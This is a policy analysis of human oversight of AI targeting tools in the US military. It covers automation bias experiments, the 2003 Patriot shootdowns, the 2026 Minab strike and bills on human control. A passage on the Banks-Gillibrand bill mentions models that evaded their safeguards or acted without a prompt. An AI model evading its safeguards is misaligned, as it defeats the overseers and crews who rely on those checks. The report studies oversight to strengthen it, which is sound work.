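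The programme office also has a stake in this question because its leaders are accountable for the schedule. Hegseth has said "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade-off makes sense if the added risk is that some projects fail early and cheaply. It makes less sense if the programme skips the test that would have revealed the failure, because the crew then bears an operational risk that no one has measured.

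An independent test of the targeting tool might take about six weeks. Running it with a fresh crew, four shifts and a set of planted errors might take one week, and planning and analysis perhaps five more. Testers could do much of the planning while the developers were still holding their monthly sessions. They would need enough staff to run the test and interpret the results, and access to the vendor's data from the start, which the contract would need to provide.

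Updates would be harder to test in time, because Hegseth's 30-day target for new models is shorter than the full test. The testers would need a standing test, with crews on call and fresh sets of planted errors ready before each model arrived. If the testing office had kept its specialists, it could build one and share it among several programmes. With five positions for all of land warfare, the office would probably have to leave the work to the service that wants the tool.

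## Whether operators can catch and correct AI errors in practice

When testers lack the time or staff to find a model's faults, the crew that uses it becomes the main safeguard. Requiring a person to approve every target helps only if that person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Experiments, two friendly-fire accidents in 2003 and the war with Iran in 2026 suggest that this ability depends heavily on what else the person can see, how long they have to decide and what their training has led them to expect.

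### How supervision goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence indicates it is wrong. An operator may approve a fuel truck that the targeting tool has marked as a launcher, even though the hose is clearly visible in the source image. The operator may also overlook a real launcher because the tool didn't mark it. A reject button can help with the first error but not the second, because the unmarked launcher never enters the queue.

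People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Training that only makes operators suspicious of a system's output could therefore also lead to deaths.

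Loss of skill takes longer to appear than a twelve-minute experiment can measure. A sergeant who used to find launchers in raw imagery gets less practice once the tool does the searching. After a year, the sergeant may be slower to recognise the tool's mistakes, and slower at the old method if the unit has to switch the tool off.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. The cadets completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

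The cadet gave a first answer, then received advice and could change it. The cadet was told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions that included advice. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier study.

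In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the matter, the civilians followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and the cadets 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This pattern is sensible and suggests that telling crews how well a model did in tests can affect how far they rely on it.

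Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could explain the results instead. The cadets scored 77% during practice and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all the effect of that gap. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Within the combined sample, knowing more about AI did not predict who would follow bad advice, which makes it harder to attribute the cadets' results to AI lessons in particular.

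The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion the much bigger problem. But the figure is probably weaker evidence of aversion than it seems. It covers 516 cadet rounds, and 236 cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

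How far does the main result carry over to a crew with the targeting tool? It is decent evidence that future officers are not especially gullible. As an estimate of how many errors a crew would catch, it is weak, for three reasons:

- The cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice. The crew sees the tool's marker first, and has to find a reason to disagree with it.
- The advice was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A tool that is right 95% of the time may teach its crew to stop checking.
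- The people at the screen will often be sergeants with years of service, and the study's proposals for further research include repeating it with non-commissioned and mid-career officers.

The earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave this task to 9,000 adults in the United States and eight other countries, but had no military sample. Participants were more likely to switch their answers when the adviser was well tested. Automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. If crews follow the same curve, an hour's introduction to AI could leave them more trusting of it than no training would. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's AI knowledge questions correctly, so it provides little evidence about experts.

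Trained crews may do better than either group of civilians. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four without such evidence used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. In the few studies where experts on familiar tasks did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. This is a good reason to run trials with real crews instead of assuming they will do as badly as students in experiments. Expertise may help less, however, when experts have been trained to trust the machine.

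### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Army's Patriot air defence system can engage targets in semi-automatic or automatic mode. A psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation "are often the most difficult to resolve".

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused any damage. It also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Two of its eleven engagements were against its own side. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

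The best public account of what operators saw concerns a British Tornado that a US Patriot missile battery shot down as it returned to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply because its equipment had a fault the crew didn't know about. The operators had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both crew members.

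The operators had followed the rules of engagement. They were "fully trained", but they had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

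They also had little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew's battery had also not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types and was broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. A person made the final decision, but almost all of that person's information came from the computer that had misidentified the aircraft.

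The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to a war with nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. If the system misread only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly one alarm in three would then be a friendly aircraft, which an operator trained for a massed attack would have no reason to expect.

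After the accidents, an Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). "Autonomous" here probably refers to batteries cut off from headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado was. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major actions, which it said would require new software, displays and training. Britain decided to fit the Tornado with a cockpit warning for any failure of its identification equipment, and to check that equipment after each take-off.

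Training was slow to improve after the accidents. In a 2013 trial, ten years later, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It had found the same in trials of two earlier software versions. DOT&E later repeated the finding, describing it as a risk to the next version if the Army did not correct it. The Army had official inquiries, a named cause and three deaths to learn from, so a programme with a vaguer duty to train its operators may well do worse.

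The comparison has limits. Patriot's classifier followed criteria that engineers had written, while the targeting tool learns from data. The Patriot crew also thought a missile was about to kill them, whereas a crew choosing a truck to strike can usually wait. This gives the second crew a better chance of catching an error, if the tool's pace leaves them time and they have another source of information to check.

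### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran has produced the most public evidence so far on American use of AI in targeting, but much of it comes from unnamed officials or articles that repeat other reporting.

On 28 February, at least one American missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab, Associated Press (2026) reported. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd were war crimes, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A court would require stronger proof. The mission said the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians.

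The military also used Maven in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that the system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. His account describes the department's general use of Maven and doesn't connect it to the school.

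What went wrong at Minab is less certain. The Associated Press reported in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of its investigation. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, had held on to it. The *New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. Satellite images support that explanation. The school building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

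The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators also found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the targeting staff missed the analyst's note because their systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said that people were at fault. It adds that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

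The claim that AI caused the error remains unproven. Critics say that overreliance on AI led to mistaken strikes and unnecessary civilian deaths. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Their letter is not evidence of whether AI was used.

If the reports about outdated data are right, a careful reviewer could have read the target's entire file and still approved the strike, because the file was wrong. This would be true whether a person or a model had proposed the target, so the distinction may matter less for the design of oversight than it seems. The reviewer needed the date of the latest image, a warning if the site had changed since the last assessment, and access to the analyst's note. A contract can require the first two, but the third also depends on the department connecting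 its own databases.

There were also few staff with time to look for such changes. In 2025 the department ended its programme for reducing civilian harm, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. They may be right about the likely effect across many operations, but nobody can show that the programme would have saved the school.

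### More recommendations for the same reviewer

Some accounts suggest that the volume of potential targets was also part of the problem in Iran. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and the *Washington Post* described the material as too much to handle. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

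Whether 1,000 targets are too many to review depends on what each check involves. At ninety seconds each, the checks would take 25 hours, which four people could manage in one shift. If someone spent an hour on each target, comparing old and new images and searching for notes, they would take 125 eight-hour shifts. A policy that a human must review every target would allow either kind of check.

In a hypothetical example, one reviewer works an eight-hour shift on the targeting tool. A proper check takes ninety seconds, so the reviewer can check 320 recommendations in a shift. One recommendation in ten is wrong, and a proper check catches 80% of these errors. If more than 320 recommendations arrive, the reviewer checks 320 chosen at random and approves the rest unread.

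| Recommendations per shift | Wrong | Errors caught | Errors approved | Share of errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 20% |
| 320 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 20% |
| 640 | 64 | 26 | 38 | 60% |
| 960 | 96 | 26 | 70 | 73% |
| 1,280 | 128 | 26 | 102 | 80% |

The number of approved errors rises in proportion to the number of recommendations up to 320. Beyond that, every additional error is approved. Doubling the volume from 320 to 640 multiplies the approved errors by six, even though the reviewer's skill and effort stay the same. In general, the number of approved errors is *e* × (*N* − *d* × *C*), where *e* is the error rate, *N* the number of recommendations, *d* the detection rate and *C* the number the reviewer can check, as long as *N* is at least *C*.

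A better model only partly solves this. If the developer halves the error rate to 5% and the unit uses the improvement to process 640 recommendations, about 19 errors get through, three times as many as with the worse model at the original pace. The department measures use and speed, so a unit could report progress on both while approving more wrong targets.

Real reviewers would probably hurry rather than approve half the list unread. If halving the time per recommendation halved the detection rate to 40%, the same 38 errors would get through at 640 recommendations. If detection fell only to 60%, about 26 would get through. Finding out which is closer would require testing crews at different speeds, which the HSI test framework's workload measures would allow. Assuming a fixed detection rate may also overestimate how many errors reviewers catch, since people tire and are tempted to stop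 looking after a long run of correct proposals.

The programme office could add a second reviewer, which at 640 recommendations would bring the approved errors down to about 13. That would give up some of the staff savings that are a large part of the system's appeal. The software could instead let unread recommendations expire. Only six errors would then be approved, but the unit would also lose 288 correct proposals, some of which might target launchers about to fire. Sorting the queue so that proposals near schools or with old images get the longest checks would sacrifice less, but it depends on the data identifying the schools, which they apparently did not do at Minab.

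These are approved recommendations rather than wrong strikes, since a commander, a lawyer or a pilot may still stop an attack. But they can only catch what the operator missed if they have different information or more time.

### What training the rules require

Existing rules require training for the people who operate these systems but include little about catching errors. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify and periodically review operators' training, Instruction 5000.87 requires updated training materials with new software releases, and Instruction 5000.95 covers the choice of training for crews and whole units. None of the three sets a minimum number of hours, a share of planted errors that an operator must catch or a deadline for retraining after an update. The directive comes closest, because it requires training in realistic conditions, but it may not cover a targeting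 tool that does not fire weapons, and its replacement is overdue. On the software pathway, a programme manager can comply by posting a new manual with each release, which leaves commanders to ensure that crews read it before their next shift.

The rules are clearer about who does this work than about who pays for it. The programme manager has to supply the materials, so the programme presumably pays for them. The crew's hours come out of the unit's time, which is scarce in war. If the service buys a licence, the vendor may offer a course, but later courses cost extra unless the contract includes them.

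Retraining needn't take much time. If 1,000 operators each spent four hours on a new model every month, the total would be 48,000 hours a year, or about 2% of their working time. Finding out what to teach them is harder, unless the contract requires the vendor to supply the old and new models' error rates for each type of target.

### Proposals for operators and displays

The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls on states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The United States launched the declaration, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It isn't legally binding and leaves the content of the training to each state.

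Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's mix of military and AI education could be a model for other groups if tests show that those groups are more prone to error. Such an education would take a long time to reach the sergeants now using Maven, and the cadets' advantage may have come from something else. A cheaper first step would be to test serving operators in the same way, using their actual tool and recommendations that are wrong as rarely as the real ones. Testers would need several shifts to see enough errors for a reliable score, or would have to plant somewhat more errors than the tool makes.

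Display design can also help operators catch errors. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or demanded too much effort could increase misplaced trust. A buyer who asks for an "explainable" targeting tool might therefore get a fluent paragraph beside each target that makes the crew more confident without giving them anything to check. It would be safer to require the tool to show the source image, its date and any conflicting sensor data.

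The experiments also suggest that, for a sample of targets, the operator could classify the vehicle from the image before the software shows the tool's answer. This would keep the operator's own skill in use, and the programme office could learn something about the model or the crew from each disagreement. It would also slow the work. The delay hardly matters for a fixed target such as a depot, but a crew under rocket fire could reasonably turn the feature off and use it only in training.

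Planted errors have a similar limit. They can be used in a simulator to measure crews' vigilance and give them practice at rejecting the system's recommendations. But if a crew missed a planted error in a live queue, it could lead to a strike unless the software automatically removed the error before anyone could act on it. A programme office that wanted to measure vigilance during operations would have to test that safeguard at least as carefully as the stop control.

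## What Congress has proposed and enacted on human control of military AI

Congress could turn safeguards such as operator training and a tested stop control into legal duties that a Secretary could not waive without congressional permission. So far it has mostly required the department to report on its own practices. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved much stronger rules in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Negotiators released a compromise text of that bill on 8 December.

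### What is already law

Congress has imposed three reporting requirements on the Department of Defense related to Directive 3000.09. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of waivers under the directive.

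These duties give some members of Congress information that officials have declined to give the public, but they don't let the committees block a waiver or a rewrite. The committees would also learn little about the targeting tool. If it counts as a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, so there would be no waiver to report. The Barrier Removal Board could also excuse the programme from the human systems integration (HSI) instruction without triggering the notice, because the notice covers only the directive.

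The 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, goes further on AI in general. It has a subtitle on the subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed adoption. Two of the others could affect operators:

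- The department must create an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will make policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems that might match people across most tasks.
- It must develop a standard way to assess the AI models it already uses, and department-wide guidelines for buying future ones.

The assessments would help a crew if they measured how many of a model's errors operators catch. If they evaluate only the model, a tool with an unreadable display could still score very well. The act also adds AI to the department's yearly cybersecurity training. This may teach a sergeant to recognise an attack on the targeting tool, but not to notice when the tool has misclassified a decoy as a launcher.

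### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). According to Arms Control Today, the AI language largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the AI language into the draft.

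The committee kept the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a list of what systems must provide. The table shows how that list applies to the targeting tool.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system | A screen that shows each proposal and its evidence | How long an operator has for each one |
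| Means of intervention or termination | Rejecting a target, suspending a class or switching off | Whether an off switch alone is enough |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Going back to searching imagery by hand | Whether the crew still has the skill |
| Adequate monitoring data | Warnings about jamming, snow or old images | What counts as adequate |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Logs of the image, model version and confidence score | How to record the "logic" of a learned model |

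The list would settle some disputes that the directive leaves open. For example, a programme that fielded a covered system with no means of termination would clearly be in breach, however its managers interpreted "appropriate". The requirement to record a model's logic is harder to meet. An engineer can print the criteria that Patriot used to classify aircraft, but a neural network has no equivalent set of criteria. The log would record the model's output and confidence score, and investigators would have to infer the reason for that output.

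The committee also wanted to write the directive's senior review into law, along with criteria for testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That same year, the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

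The draft would also bar the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would prohibit. Another provision, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The nuclear ban is fairly easy to apply, but the ban on lethal force depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define.

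Several shorter provisions in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) concern operators or the rules for buying their software. Section 1649 calls for an assessment of how AI affects warfighters' skills and readiness, which could show whether crews are losing the ability to work without AI. Section 1650 covers sourcing requirements for AI outputs. If it obliged the targeting tool to show where each proposal came from, it would help crews more than a general demand for explainable AI. Section 802 would withhold funds until the department reports on the Software Acquisition Pathway and revises how it implements the pathway. The department could use those revisions to add an oversight document to the pathway's main review gate, as Lugo and Davis want.

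### How the competing bills treat operators

Senator Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The definition also includes training, so a readable display would not be enough if the crew had not learned the system's weaknesses.

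Kelly's bill has the most detailed provisions on training. Operators would take regular tests of their ability to identify targets, assess threats and carry out engagements manually. The department would set up separate courses for operators, commanders and supervisors, and certify people in working with the system as well as in running it. They would practise without GPS and under electronic attack, and retrain when the software changed. The retraining requirement would fill a gap in the department's instructions, which require updated materials but set no deadline for crews to learn them. Operators could also report an unreliable system or a poor interface without fear of reprisal.

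The operational test office would have to certify compliance before the military could field autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The office would also have 18 months to publish test standards, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The targeting tool would not need the certificate because a person approves each target, but its testers could use the benchmarks.

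Kelly's incident repository would be modelled on aviation safety reporting. Reportable events include failures in the interaction between people and machines, and cases where AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Read literally, this definition could cover many of the wrong proposals a crew rejects. If a tool makes 320 recommendations in a shift and one in ten is wrong, one screen running around the clock would generate up to 96 reports a day, or about 35,000 a year. The software could file these automatically from the decision logs, and people would write up only the serious or unusual ones.

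Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to naming the targeting tool. It would apply whenever the department designs, buys or uses an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system that uses AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. The system would have to give operators feedback in real or near-real time, including on the quality and sufficiency of its data. Such feedback could include a warning about old imagery, which might have helped at Minab. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames that strike on people who "failed to update a database" and others who built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

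But the exceptions in Schiff's bill could exempt the tool. Most of the bill would not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, or to a system with the "sole purpose and outcome of identifying potential targets" without further human involvement. The tool passes its proposals to an operator, so the identification exception probably doesn't apply, but a vendor could argue that identifying targets is all its software does. The testing requirements would still apply to a weapon system that used the identification exception.

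Under those requirements, testers may check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge recommendations. This is the idea most relevant to a hurried crew, but because the bill says "may", a programme could skip the check. Changing the word to "shall" would probably help operators more than most of the bill's longer provisions.

Schiff's bill would also hold a named commander accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That officer might be a general who could order more staff or a slower pace but has never seen the crew's screen, and so is poorly placed to notice that an operator has begun approving everything.

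The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the department would then have 180 days to review systems already in use. The department would have to stop using any system that it could not attest was compliant. Yet the plan for fixing such a system may include a reason to keep using it in the meantime, and a separate report must justify keeping non-compliant systems in the field. Congress would need to settle which instruction prevails before a unit had to decide whether to switch off a targeting tool.

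The remaining bills differ mainly in emphasis. The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), combines review and verification requirements with a policy of "maximizing autonomy". Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) lets the Secretary designate "high-consequence" uses of AI and expressly includes intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations. That wording covers the targeting tool whether or not it counts as a weapon. Senator Elissa Slotkin also introduced a proposal. Arms Control Today found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

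### The October bill on frontier models

In October, Gillibrand joined Republican Senator Jim Banks on the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill about the companies that supply the military with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill, which would give the Secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Its subject closely matches section 1634 of the Senate committee's June draft.

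The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and past incidents, including those in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they knew it was material.

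Banks wants the Pentagon to have "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without commonsense guardrails. In May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use", so the Pentagon now needs to know if one of those models has been behaving strangely elsewhere.

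The reports would go to the department, so crews would benefit only indirectly. If a vendor found that its model sometimes invents sources and took the full seven days to report it, the department would then have to work out which tools contain the model and warn the units that use them. The $100 million threshold may also exclude a small firm that supplies a targeting model to a larger contractor. A model can also be secure and properly certified but still recognise launchers poorly in snow.

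### Objections and replies

Critics of detailed legislation worry that it will be too rigid for a technology that changes every few months. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compares the two chambers' bills and finds the House more favourable to industry and innovation, while the Senate "at times has adopted a more rigid approach". The Senate's approach includes many reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Field's judgment covers acquisition and technology policy broadly, not just the AI framework.

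The Senate proposals on human control allow some flexibility. The design requirements in Kelly's bill apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and its duties on supervision, termination and manual control apply "when appropriate given system design". The bill also protects the development of systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Some flexibility is necessary because nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight, and a missile may have no radio link in its last seconds.

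But a company could design a weapon without a link and then argue that the design makes termination inappropriate. The qualification would be safer if programmes had to explain in writing why they left out a control, and the official approving the weapon had to agree.

The objection about speed is stronger. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page case for the bill, promises faster acquisition, fewer "needless regulations" and quicker progress on autonomous systems. Kelly's certificate would require retesting after any significant software update. If ten autonomous weapons each received a new model every month, the operational test office would have to consider 120 certifications a year. If each test took six weeks, about 14 would be under way at any time, and every model would be out of date before its test ended. The office had 45 civilian positions in January and could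 not properly supervise that much testing.

Supporters can reply that most updates don't have to count as significant. The bill doesn't define "significant", so the department could tie it to a measured change, such as a rise of two percentage points in errors on any type of target. It could clear all other updates with a short standing test. This would avoid delays in most months, but it would give programmes an incentive to set the threshold high.

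Supporters can also point out that the committee wants the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Neither the committee nor Kelly proposes to ban autonomous weapons. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomes the review requirements and the incident repository as important steps as AI becomes more integrated into the military.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak or too vague. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. The committee's list makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, but it mostly describes what the machine must allow and doesn't specify how much checking a person has to do. A crew with every control on the list could therefore approve 640 proposals in a shift without opening any images.

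Congress could close much of that gap by requiring every programme to write its own testable standard for human judgment before testing starts. A lenient programme would set an easy standard, but Congress could ask to see it.

### The text released in December

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes the December text as a product of the bill it reported in June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported that lawmakers had released the compromise but did not report a vote on it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) said the two chambers had released versions of the bill.

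These accounts do not show whether the Senate committee's framework on human control survived the negotiations. The committee's announcement lists no individual provisions, and The Defense Post concentrates on spending and the war with Iran. The procurement and research titles of the House of Representatives text include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, but not the framework. The Senate committee had put the framework in a different title, on cyber and AI, so its absence from these two does not show that it was dropped.

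Committee approval did not guarantee that a provision would stay in the bill. The June draft included a section renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War, and The Defense Post reports that the December text does not make that change. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Programme offices should treat the framework as a proposal until someone confirms that it is in the final act.

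If it did survive, its effect would depend heavily on its wording. A duty that covers any "artificial intelligence capability" would probably apply to the targeting tool, while one limited to autonomous weapons would not. The framework could also limit the president's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say Kelly's provision would effectively override that order by keeping people in the steps that lead to a strike. That may be too strong, since the department could still rewrite the directive as long as the new version complied with the statute.

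### How the measures fare on the five tests

The table applies the five tests of adequacy to each measure as enacted or proposed.

| Measure | Written duty | Document or review gate | Contract | Tests with operators | Staff and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting laws on Directive 3000.09 | To inform Congress | Reports and notices | No | No | Committees learn of decisions but cannot block them |
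| 2026 act's model assessments | To assess models | Depends on the framework | Possibly, through buying guidelines | Depends on the framework | Steering committee sets policy |
| Senate committee framework | Yes | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Not directly | Partly: tests must be realistic | Testing office, with fewer staff |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | Yes, with qualifications | Certificate for unsupervised weapons | Not directly | Benchmarks for people and machines together | Testing office can withhold the certificate |
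| Schiff | Yes, with exceptions | Senior reviews; attestation for systems in use | Not directly | Optional check on operators' time | Secretary must stop non-compliant systems |
| Banks-Gillibrand | Yes, on vendors' security | Certification every 90 days | Yes, through rules for large vendors | No | Department receives the reports |

The bills that cover operators most fully place their duties on the Secretary, who would still have to pass them on to suppliers. Banks and Gillibrand would have the department regulate suppliers directly, but mainly on security. Congress could extend their approach to operators by adding error rates for each type of target to what vendors must report, and requiring the department to send those figures to crews before they start using a new model.
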